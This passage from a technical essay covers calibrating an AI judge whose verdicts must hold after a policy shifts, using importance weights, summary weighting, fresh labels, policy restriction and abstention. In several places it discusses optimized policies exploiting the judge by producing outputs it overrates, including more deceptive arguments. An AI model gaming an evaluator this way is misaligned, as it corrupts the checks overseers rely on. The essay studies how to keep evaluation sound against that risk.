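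They calculated that poor overlap inflated the standard errors for these three policies by factors of 24 to 61. Low coverage explains little of this. When s is 0.90, s/√b is about 2.1 for the larger model, which had the lowest coverage, and 1.3 for the different system prompt. If the reported factors are the product of s/√b and √(1 + χ²_group), most of the inflation comes from differences within the typical region.

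The measure can also be high when the calibration data lack a whole category. In the example with rare tables, the new policy still writes short answers and long arguments 60% of the time, so the old policy's outputs are also typical of the new one. If tables are about as predictable per token as other outputs, roughly 90% of the old outputs meet the limit. The measure is then well above 70%, even though the calibration set has no tables. Landesberg and Narayan also compare the distributions of the judge's scores under the two policies, but this comparison won't reveal the gap if the judge scores tables much like other outputs.

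### A nearly identical policy with an ESS of 26%

The policy with a new random seed tested the weights themselves. It used the same model and prompt as the base policy, so every true weight was 1 and the ESS should have been 100%, but the measured ESS was 26%. For the same reason, 90% of the old outputs should have been typical of the new policy, but only 79.6% were.

Small errors per token can cause this. If errors in the log-weights followed a bell curve, a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats per text would reduce the ESS to 26%. Independent errors of about 0.08 nats per token would add up to that over 200 tokens. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the errors come from differences in how the software splits text into tokens, from rounding, and from a service that does not always return the same probabilities for the same text.

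After stabilization, this policy's ESS was 99%, which was appropriate because its correct weights are all equal. But stabilization also raised the ESS to 95% for the policy with a different system prompt, whose correct weights are presumably not all equal.

Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of faulty log-probabilities from that of poor coverage. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how well weighting would have worked with exact weights, so they simulated that case with artificial texts. For the two larger shifts, the share of old outputs typical of the new policy fell from more than 80% at 25 tokens to less than 1% at 400 tokens. The error of the weighted estimates grew by a factor of 20 to 50, while the error with fresh outputs stayed at about 0.01. The problem was much milder for the smallest shift.

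In that simulation, quality depended only on the first token. Weighting by the first token alone would have avoided the growing error, because the later tokens added variance but no information about quality. The simulation confirms that whole-text weights become impractical as texts get longer, but it does not show that the old outputs lacked the information needed to estimate quality.

The study estimated only average scores, while a calibrated judge needs a threshold that limits errors among accepted verdicts. Some of the tested shifts might matter less for setting that threshold, and others more. GPT-5's scores may also agree with those of GPT-4.1 nano, another OpenAI model, more than human ratings would, which would make the results with fresh outputs look better than they should. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a method that includes auditing each new policy with fresh labels. They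 also develop the software library for that method, although they report that they had expected weighting to work.

### ESS is not a general measure of uncertainty

Even when no outputs are missing, the ESS does not determine how uncertain an estimate is, because it ignores how much the labels vary. Estimates with the same weights can have very different errors. Dutta, Liu and Tang (2026) argue in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that the ESS is a practical approximation for one kind of estimate, the normalized weighted average.

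Under the mild shift, the ESS is about 305 regardless of which outputs the judge gets wrong, but the standard error of its weighted error rate varies. If the judge is wrong about 2% of short answers and 14% of long arguments, the standard error is about 2.0 percentage points. If the two error rates are swapped, it is about 0.8 points. The ESS formula assumes that labels vary equally at every weight, which is not true when the judge makes more mistakes on the outputs optimization favors.

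Dutta and colleagues add that the ESS cannot be used to compare a weighted average with methods that work differently, such as scoring fresh outputs, which uses no importance weights and so has no comparable ESS. They recommend reporting the width of confidence intervals and checking in simulations how often those intervals contain the true value.

Landesberg and Narayan's experiment gives some support to this recommendation. With stabilized weights, the 95% intervals contained the true average about 99% of the time, but they were very wide. Their interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width, was about 0.57, compared with 0.06 for fresh outputs. A developer would have seen from the intervals that the estimates could not rank the policies, but might have concluded from the ESS of more than 80% that they could.

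But an interval computed only from the calibration outputs can also fail to reflect an absent category. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 30 of 500 outputs in a set without tables. The weights are all equal, so the usual 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 4% to 8%. If the judge is wrong on 30% of tables, its true error rate across all of Q is 15.6%. The developer would know the true rate, and see that the interval excludes it, only in a simulation.

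## What can restore a guarantee

In the argument from World A and World B, every label comes from P, and the developer assumes nothing about how people would label outputs that P cannot produce. The judge can therefore safely accept only a few of these unreachable outputs. To do better, the developer can assume that a short summary of an output determines how often people agree with the judge, collect labels for the new policy's outputs, or stop the new policy from producing unreachable outputs. Otherwise, the judge must detect unfamiliar outputs and abstain on them. Clipping the weights, as Wang and Goel do, adds no information about unreachable outputs, so it helps only when the poorly covered share of Q is smaller than alpha.

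### Weighting a summary instead of the text

Let z be a short summary of an output, such as its length or a few ratings of its reasoning. The developer can weight each calibration label by the summary's ratio, q(z)/p(z), instead of the full text's ratio. If P covers Q, a summary's weight is the average weight, under P, of the texts that share it. Averaging smooths out extreme weights, so the predicted effective sample size (ESS) is never lower than with full-text weights. An unreachable text can also have a summary that is common under P.

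In an ICML workshop paper, *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method called Robust Weighted Conformal Inference. They argue that ordinary weighting fails on text because the full text contains too much information, so they compute the weights on a structured summary meant to explain the judge's errors. They prove that weighted conformal prediction reaches its target coverage with these weights. When they changed the evaluated model, the response policy or the topic in their tests, coverage came closer to the target than with other calibration methods.

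*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) states the method's two assumptions. Every summary that occurs under Q must also occur under P, and the distribution of correct labels for a given summary must be approximately the same under both. The developer can check the first assumption with unlabelled outputs, but checking the second requires labels that the developer does not have.

A short calculation shows what happens when the second assumption fails. Let h be 1 if the judge disagrees with people about an output and 0 otherwise. If P covers Q, the true error rate under Q exceeds the summary-weighted estimate by

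E_Q[h] − E_P[w(z)·h] = E_P[Cov(w(x), h | z)].

The right-hand side is the covariance between a text's weight and the judge's error among texts with the same summary, averaged over all summaries. It is positive when, among texts with the same summary, the ones that became more common are the ones the judge gets wrong.

Optimizing against a judge tends to produce this pattern. In an earlier example, the judge overrated the top-scoring 2% of the old policy's outputs, and best-of-16 sampling raised its error rate from 6.9% to 18%. If the summary records only length and topic, and the overrated outputs don't differ from the rest in either, every summary has a weight of 1. The weighted estimate stays at 6.9%, which is 11 points too low, and the effective sample size is 500 out of 500.

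Adding the score to the summary would correct this. Under best-of-N sampling, a text's weight depends only on its score rank, so outputs with the same rank keep their original proportions. A summary containing only the rank therefore satisfies the second assumption exactly. But this summary gives the same weights as the full texts, so 500 labels still have an effective sample size of only 61. A summary improves overlap only by ignoring some differences in weight, which is safe only if the judge's errors are unrelated to those differences.

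### Coverage while a policy is in training

Lee and colleagues used summary-based intervals as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the policy moves away from the calibration data at every update. In their simplest task, GPT-2-small picks one of ten words. A hidden rule ranks the words mainly by length and gives rewards from 0.1 to 1.0. The summary includes five features of the chosen word, such as how common it is and whether it can be a noun, but leaves out its length.

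The researchers used 100 labelled prompts to fit a model that predicts the reward from the summary and another 100 to calibrate the intervals. They kept these labels fixed. At every update, they used a classifier to compute new weights by comparing the summaries of fresh outputs with those of the original policy's outputs.

With a 90% target, coverage averaged between 92.6% and 94.4% for the eight training methods they compared. For their own method it was 93.1%, and the intervals averaged 0.36 in width. The policy trained with this method picked the best word 39% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

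This is encouraging, but the task avoids most of the difficulties of a real judge. A policy that can only choose among ten words cannot produce a new kind of answer. The summary came from word statistics, so the policy was not learning to exploit an AI judge. The coverage figures are also averages over all ten passes through the training data, so excess coverage at the start could hide a shortfall near the end.

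A larger experiment used an AI judge to produce the summaries and labelled mathematics problems to calibrate the rewards for MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The trained model averaged 56.6% on three benchmarks outside mathematics, compared with 52.9% for the best competing method using the same amount of labelled data. Each figure comes from one training run. The improvement shows that the intervals made useful rewards, which they can do without valid coverage.

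### Auditing the summary with fresh labels

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing the second assumption directly. In their method, the summary is the judge's score, sometimes combined with answer length. They use labelled outputs of the base policy to learn how to predict the GPT-5 score from the summary. For each new policy, they collect GPT-5 scores for a small sample of its outputs and test whether the average difference between actual and predicted scores is zero.

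Three of Landesberg and Narayan's four new policies passed. The deliberately unhelpful one failed, with an average difference of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, because its answers were much worse than the judge's scores indicated. When a policy fails, they either recalibrate with labels from that policy or decline to report its absolute score.

The result shows that the relationship between a judge's score and the correct label can break down badly, and that a modest number of labels can reveal this. It does not show how far ordinary optimization would break the relationship, because this policy was made bad through instructions rather than by training it to raise the judge's scores.

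Passing the audit is also not enough to show that the judge is calibrated. A judge may overrate some answers and underrate others by the same amount, so that the average difference is zero. A confidence threshold keeps only the verdicts the judge is confident about, and these may be its verdicts on the answers it overrates.

Smaller violations of the assumption about the summary are also hard to detect. With 100 accepted labels and a true error rate of 8%, the standard error is 2.7 points, so an audit could easily miss a rise from 8% to 12%. The developer could instead apply the binomial bound to the same 100 labels. This requires no assumption about the summary, and it certifies the threshold if the judge disagrees with people on at most five labels.

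### Reusing a calibration across models

Another way to save labels is to measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct its results for other models. Suppose the judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it marks as correct, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers it marks as incorrect. If the judge marks a share v of a model's answers as correct, the corrected accuracy is

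(v + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this kind of correction remains unbiased under a shift between calibration and test data. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this requires correctness to serve as the summary, meaning that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on which model wrote it.

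The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Suppose the judge's specificity is d lower for the new model than in the calibration data, because the new model's wrong answers are more convincing, while its sensitivity stays the same. If the new model's true accuracy is θ, substituting into the formula gives an overestimate of

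d·(1 − θ) / J.

With d = 0.10 and θ = 0.60, this is 8 percentage points when J is 0.5 and 40 points when J is 0.1. The correction therefore magnifies any change in the judge's error rates, most of all when the judge is poor.

Fiedler measured J for two judges on answers that two ordinary models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to MMLU-Pro questions in mathematics and biology.

| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3's answers | J for Qwen 2.5's answers | Difference, with 95% interval |
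|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

In biology, both judges were far better at assessing one model's answers than the other's. In one comparison, a shared calibration led to a confident conclusion that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction had larger bias and worse interval coverage than the judge's raw results. A method that used separate labels for each model stayed close to its nominal coverage.

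These results qualify the reassuring Chatbot Arena test by Jung and colleagues, which mixed several models on each side. A developer who has optimized a single policy faces the situation Fiedler studied, with the added risk that optimization has favoured outputs the judge gets wrong. Fiedler notes that checking whether J is stable takes labels from every model, which in many settings removes part of the potential saving.

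Similar failures can occur without a new model. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) keeps the judge and its set of responses fixed and studies whether a correction to the judge's confidence, learned in one subject area, works in another. *CS-WCP* (2026) addresses the easier case, in which the list of traffic groups is fixed but their proportions change by an uncertain amount. Such a method suits the mild shift from quick facts to arguments, but it cannot detect when arguments within a group become more deceptive.

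### Labelling some of the new policy's outputs

Suppose that a share e of the calibration labels comes from Q and the rest from P. The density of the combined set is (1 − e)·p(x) + e·q(x), so an output's weight becomes

w_mix = q(x) / ((1 − e)·p(x) + e·q(x)) ≤ 1/e.

The limit holds because the denominator is at least e·q(x). If 100 of the 500 labels come from the new policy, e is 0.2 and no weight can exceed 5. An unreachable output has p(x) = 0, so its weight is exactly 5. The missing mass is now zero because the mixture can produce everything that Q can.

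In the example where the old policy writes one table in 10,000 outputs, a table's weight falls from 4,000 to just under 5, and the weight of other outputs rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The calibration set now contains about 40 tables, where it usually had none. The following table gives the predicted ESS of different calibration sets, assuming exact weights.

| Shift | 500 old labels | 100 new labels alone | 400 old and 100 new labels |
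|---|---|---|---|
| Mild change in the mix of prompts | 305 | 100 | 352 |
| Best-of-16, single outputs | 61 | 100 | 164 |
| Tables, one in 10,000 under P | 0.3 | 100 | 209 |
| KL divergence of 10 nats | close to 0 | 100 | 104 |

The average squared weight is at most 1/e, so the predicted ESS of the mixture is at least the number of new labels. How much the old labels add depends on how much the two policies' outputs overlap. The last row assumes roughly normal log-weights. There, the outputs differ so much that almost every old label gets a weight near zero, and 400 old labels add about as much as four new ones.

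The old labels contribute less when the developer needs a bound that holds with high confidence. Rejection sampling with a largest weight of 5 keeps an average of 100 of the 500 labels. That equals the number of new labels, so for the tables the developer would do just as well without the old ones. Under best-of-16 sampling, the largest weight falls from 16 to 4, so rejection sampling keeps about 125 labels, only 25 more than the number of new labels. The betting test keeps every label and may make better use of the old ones.

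If the developer calibrates only on new labels, the calibration distribution is Q itself, so the developer needs no weights, and therefore no log-probabilities or classifier. The exact binomial bound applies as it did at the start. With 100 accepted labels, a judge whose true selective error is 3% passes about 92% of the time. If its true error is 5%, it passes about 62% of the time with 100 accepted labels and about 92% with 200. For a large shift, this is probably the best way to spend a labelling budget.

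If the developer mixes old and new labels, a classifier can estimate the weights more safely than before. An output's weight in the mixture equals the probability that it came from Q, divided by e, so with e = 0.2 no weight can exceed 5. A classifier that separates the two sources perfectly gives old labels a weight of 0 and new labels a weight of 5, which is the same as calibrating on new labels alone. A classifier that cannot tell them apart is still harmful, because it gives every label a weight of 1, and tables then count as 8% of outputs instead of 40%.

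The mixture formula also assumes that the source of each label is chosen at random. With 500 labels and e = 0.2, the number of new labels would then average 100, with a standard deviation of about 9. Fixing the number at 100 is more convenient, but the labels are then no longer independent draws from one distribution, so the finite-sample proofs do not apply without changes.

### Why each update renews the cost

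The cap of 1/e applies only to the policy that supplied the new labels. If the next update teaches the model to answer with diagrams, the developer again has no labels for a large part of Q. Updates that add no new kinds of output can also undo the benefit. For example, applying best-of-16 sampling again to a policy that already imitates its best-of-16 outputs produces weights of up to 16 relative to that policy.

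If the developer buys 100 labels after each of ten updates and keeps all the earlier ones, the pool grows from the original 400 labels to 1,400. The latest policy supplied one in fourteen of these, so its weights cannot exceed 14. The latest 100 labels still keep the ESS at 100 or more, but by then the developer has paid for 1,000 new labels. The earlier labels add to the ESS only as far as the policies that produced them overlap with the latest one.

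Reinforcement learning can change a policy thousands of times, and nobody can label outputs after every step. A developer could label outputs only from the versions intended for release, and use importance weights for small changes since the last labelled version. This limits weighting to cases where it works, provided the developer checks the new outputs as well as the effective sample size.

### Restricting the new policy

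A developer who cannot move the calibration data towards the new policy can move the policy towards the data. In Conformal Policy Control, Prinster and colleagues change the policy's density to

min(q(x), cap · p(x)) / Z,

where Z rescales the result so that it sums to 1. An output may become more probable than it was under the old policy, but only up to a limit. After rescaling, the largest importance weight is cap/Z. A small enough cap reproduces the old policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

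The developer can sample from the restricted policy without retraining the model. The developer draws an output from the new policy, keeps it with probability min(1, cap/w), and draws again if it is discarded. Z is the share of draws the developer keeps. When the cap is small, drawing from the old policy with a different acceptance rule is more efficient.

Restricting best-of-16 sampling can take little extra computation. With a cap of 4, Z is 0.58, so each final output requires an average of 1.7 best-of-16 winners.

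| | Best-of-16 | Best-of-16 with a cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of outscoring an old output | 94% | 92% |
| Largest weight | 16 | 6.9 |
| ESS of 500 labels | 61 | 90 |
| Labels left after rejection sampling | 31 | 73 |
| Disagreements allowed | 0 | 3 |
| Chance of certifying a judge with 3% error | 39% | 82% |

For the last three rows, we assume that the judge accepts every surviving output and that the developer fixed the cap before looking at the labels. The original high-confidence guarantee then applies to the restricted policy, but the restriction lowers the win rate by two points and requires some additional computation.

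Restriction loses much more of the improvement when that improvement comes from outputs the old policy hardly ever wrote. In the example with rare tables, a cap of 4 reduces tables from 40% of outputs to less than 0.1%. Allowing them to make up even 10% would require a cap of 667 and give each table a weight of 1,000. If users like the new policy because of its tables, the restriction removes the improvement.

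Long texts have the same problem. Suppose the KL divergence between the policies is 10 nats and the log-weights are roughly normal. Capping the weights at 1 keeps only the probability the two policies share, about 2.5%, and after rescaling the largest weight is about 39. In a conformal calculation with 500 labels, one new output with that weight uses up about 7 of the 10 percentage points in alpha. The cap would have to be lower to leave much room for actual errors.

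### Choosing the cap from the old policy's data

Prinster and colleagues use the calibration data to choose the cap instead of fixing it in advance. Their procedure requires each output's loss to be between 0 and a known maximum, and the old policy's average loss to be at most alpha.

1. List possible caps from lowest to highest.
2. For each cap, compute the weights of the calibration outputs under the restricted policy, and the largest weight that a new output could have.
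3. Compute the weighted average loss, including an imaginary new output with that largest weight and the worst possible loss.
4. Stop when this average first exceeds alpha, and use the last cap that passed.

To control selective error, the developer can set the loss to 1 for an accepted verdict that disagrees with the human label, 0 for an accepted verdict that agrees, and alpha for an abstention. The average loss is at most alpha exactly when the selective error is at most alpha. The old policy meets the requirement if the judge's original guarantee held.

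Choosing among policies with the same data used to check them normally biases the check, because a policy can look safe by luck. Prinster and colleagues limit this bias by requiring the choice to be stable. For alpha = 0.10 and losses of at most 1, their theorem bounds the expected loss by 0.10 + 0.90·r, where r is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration record is left out instead of another. If r is 5%, the bound is 14.5% rather than 10%. The theorem also assumes some smoothness, but only in how the policy changes with the cap. The formula for the restricted policy ensures this, so the theorem avoids the unverifiable assumption about human labels that the smoothness-based methods rely on.

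The theorem also assumes that the policies can all produce the same outputs and that the weights are exact. Exact weights require too much computation after several rounds of training, because each policy depends on earlier data. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample. If the sample misses the outputs with the largest weights, the estimate can be too low and the guarantee can fail.

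The method's most relevant test was a search for sequences that satisfy a hidden set of rules, a synthetic stand-in for designing biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters generated 32-token sequences, received scores for them and was retrained on the results. Without a restriction, the share of sequences that broke the rules quickly rose above 80%. With a restriction, Prinster and colleagues could control this share by setting alpha, and the scores still improved. Limits above 60% led to slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model produced fewer invalid sequences.

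A second test selected training data for regression models on three datasets, allowing at most 20% of selections to break a constraint. The method stayed within this limit while prediction error fell, and in some cases the error was lower than without a restriction. A third experiment, on medical question answering, tested a related procedure that filters false claims from answers without restricting a policy. Over 25 random splits, the share of false claims among those it kept was at or below every target, and it kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

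These experiments show that a restriction can control risk without preventing improvement. They are less informative about strict limits on long texts, because a limit of 60% is much looser than the 10% in the running example and 32 tokens is a short text. None of the tests involved an AI judge whose verdicts people had to confirm.

### A guarantee for most calibration sets

Conformal Policy Control limits the expected loss to alpha on average over calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set may deploy a policy that exceeds alpha. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for the stricter guarantee that the selected policy exceeds alpha with probability at most delta.

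They first replace the approximate weights with weights computed from a grid. The grid has one row for each round of training and one column for each output, and each entry is the probability that the round's policy assigned to that output. They repeatedly rescale the rows and columns until each sums to 1, a procedure called the Sinkhorn algorithm. The last row gives the weights for the policy under consideration. They prove that the upper bound on the variance of the resulting risk estimate is no larger than the bound for standard importance weighting.

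Next, they account for the choice among policies. Any candidate's estimated risk may be lower than its true risk, so they estimate how large the biggest shortfall among all candidates is likely to be. They add this margin to every estimate and keep only the candidates whose adjusted estimates are at or below alpha. If the margin is correct, then with probability at least 1 − delta no unsafe candidate passes, so the developer may choose any candidate that does.

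The margin comes from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by randomly reweighting the observed data. The guarantee is therefore asymptotic, meaning that the failure rate is certain to approach delta or less only as the number of rounds grows. For 500 labels, it cannot replace the exact binomial bound. A bootstrap also cannot make up for a cap that lets through kinds of output missing from the observed data, because it only reweights those data.

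Guo and colleagues report that the method maintained its target risk in a simulated decision problem, a benchmark for safe question answering and a task of filtering medical claims. But the new weights do not create overlap. Guo and colleagues prove that the exact weights their method approximates are ordinary normalized importance weights when all the calibration data come from one fixed policy.

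### Abstaining on unfamiliar outputs

The judge can also abstain whenever an output is too unlike the calibration data. If the weights are exact, the simplest rule is to abstain when w exceeds a limit C. The developer then calibrates the confidence threshold using only calibration outputs for which w is at most C. The guarantee covers every verdict the judge gives under Q and requires no assumption about how people would label the outputs it abstains on.

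This works very well for the rare tables. The judge abstains on the 40% of outputs that are tables, and every other output has a weight of 0.6. Because these weights are equal, every ordinary label counts fully. The judge previously had to abstain on everything because of a weight of 4,000. Now it can again assess short answers and long arguments, and it can accept up to 60% of outputs.

Gradual shifts are different, as the following figures for 500 labels show. The last column gives the labels that survive rejection sampling.

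| Shift | Abstain if the weight exceeds | Highest possible acceptance rate | Labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, one in 10,000 under P | 1 | 60% | 500 |
| Best-of-16, single outputs | never | 100% | 31 |
| Best-of-16, single outputs | 10 | 61% | 30 |
| Best-of-16, single outputs | 4 | 23% | 28 |
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 10 | 4% | 2 |
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 0.02 | 0.1% | 23 |

Under best-of-16 sampling, abstaining on the most heavily weighted outputs does not increase the number of labels that survive. A lower weight limit raises each remaining label's chance of surviving, but it also removes the labels most likely to survive. On average, one in 16 eligible labels survives whatever the limit, and a lower limit leaves slightly fewer eligible. Restricting the policy helped because it replaced the heavily weighted outputs with others, whereas an abstaining judge only refuses to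 assess them.

In the last two rows, most optimized outputs are distinguishable from the old ones. To keep the 22 labels that certification requires, the judge has to abstain on about 99.9% of the new policy's outputs, so the guarantee covers almost none of them.

Without exact weights, the developer needs a classifier to recognize unfamiliar outputs, and the guarantee depends on what that classifier can recognize. Suppose the developer makes the judge abstain on more outputs until no classifier in some family can find a set of accepted outputs that is more than 2 percentage points more common under Q than under P. If some classifier in the family can pick out exactly the outputs that the judge accepts and gets wrong, these errors are at most 2 points more common under Q. If they make up 3% of outputs under P, they make up at most 5% under Q.

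This adds the assumption that the judge's mistakes follow a pattern simple enough for the family to describe. A classifier that uses only length will accept tables as readily as arguments of the same length, so the bound fails if the judge is wrong about tables. The bound also weakens as the judge abstains more. Errors on 5% of all outputs amount to a selective error of 10% if the judge accepts half of all outputs, but 25% if it accepts a fifth.

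A developer can also monitor for unfamiliar outputs over time. *WATCH* (2025) describes a monitoring method that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for severe ones, including the appearance of outputs that the original data do not cover, while controlling the rate of false alarms. The developer can use such an alarm to decide when to stop relying on an old calibration set, but people still have to label new outputs before the judge can resume with a guarantee.

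Many of the differences a classifier finds will be unrelated to the judge's reliability. If the new policy begins every answer with a greeting, a classifier can identify nearly all of its outputs, and the judge abstains on answers it would have assessed correctly. The developer can recover those verdicts by removing the greeting from the classifier's features, but this is safe only if people's agreement with the judge does not depend on the greeting, which is the same kind of assumption that summary-based weighting requires.
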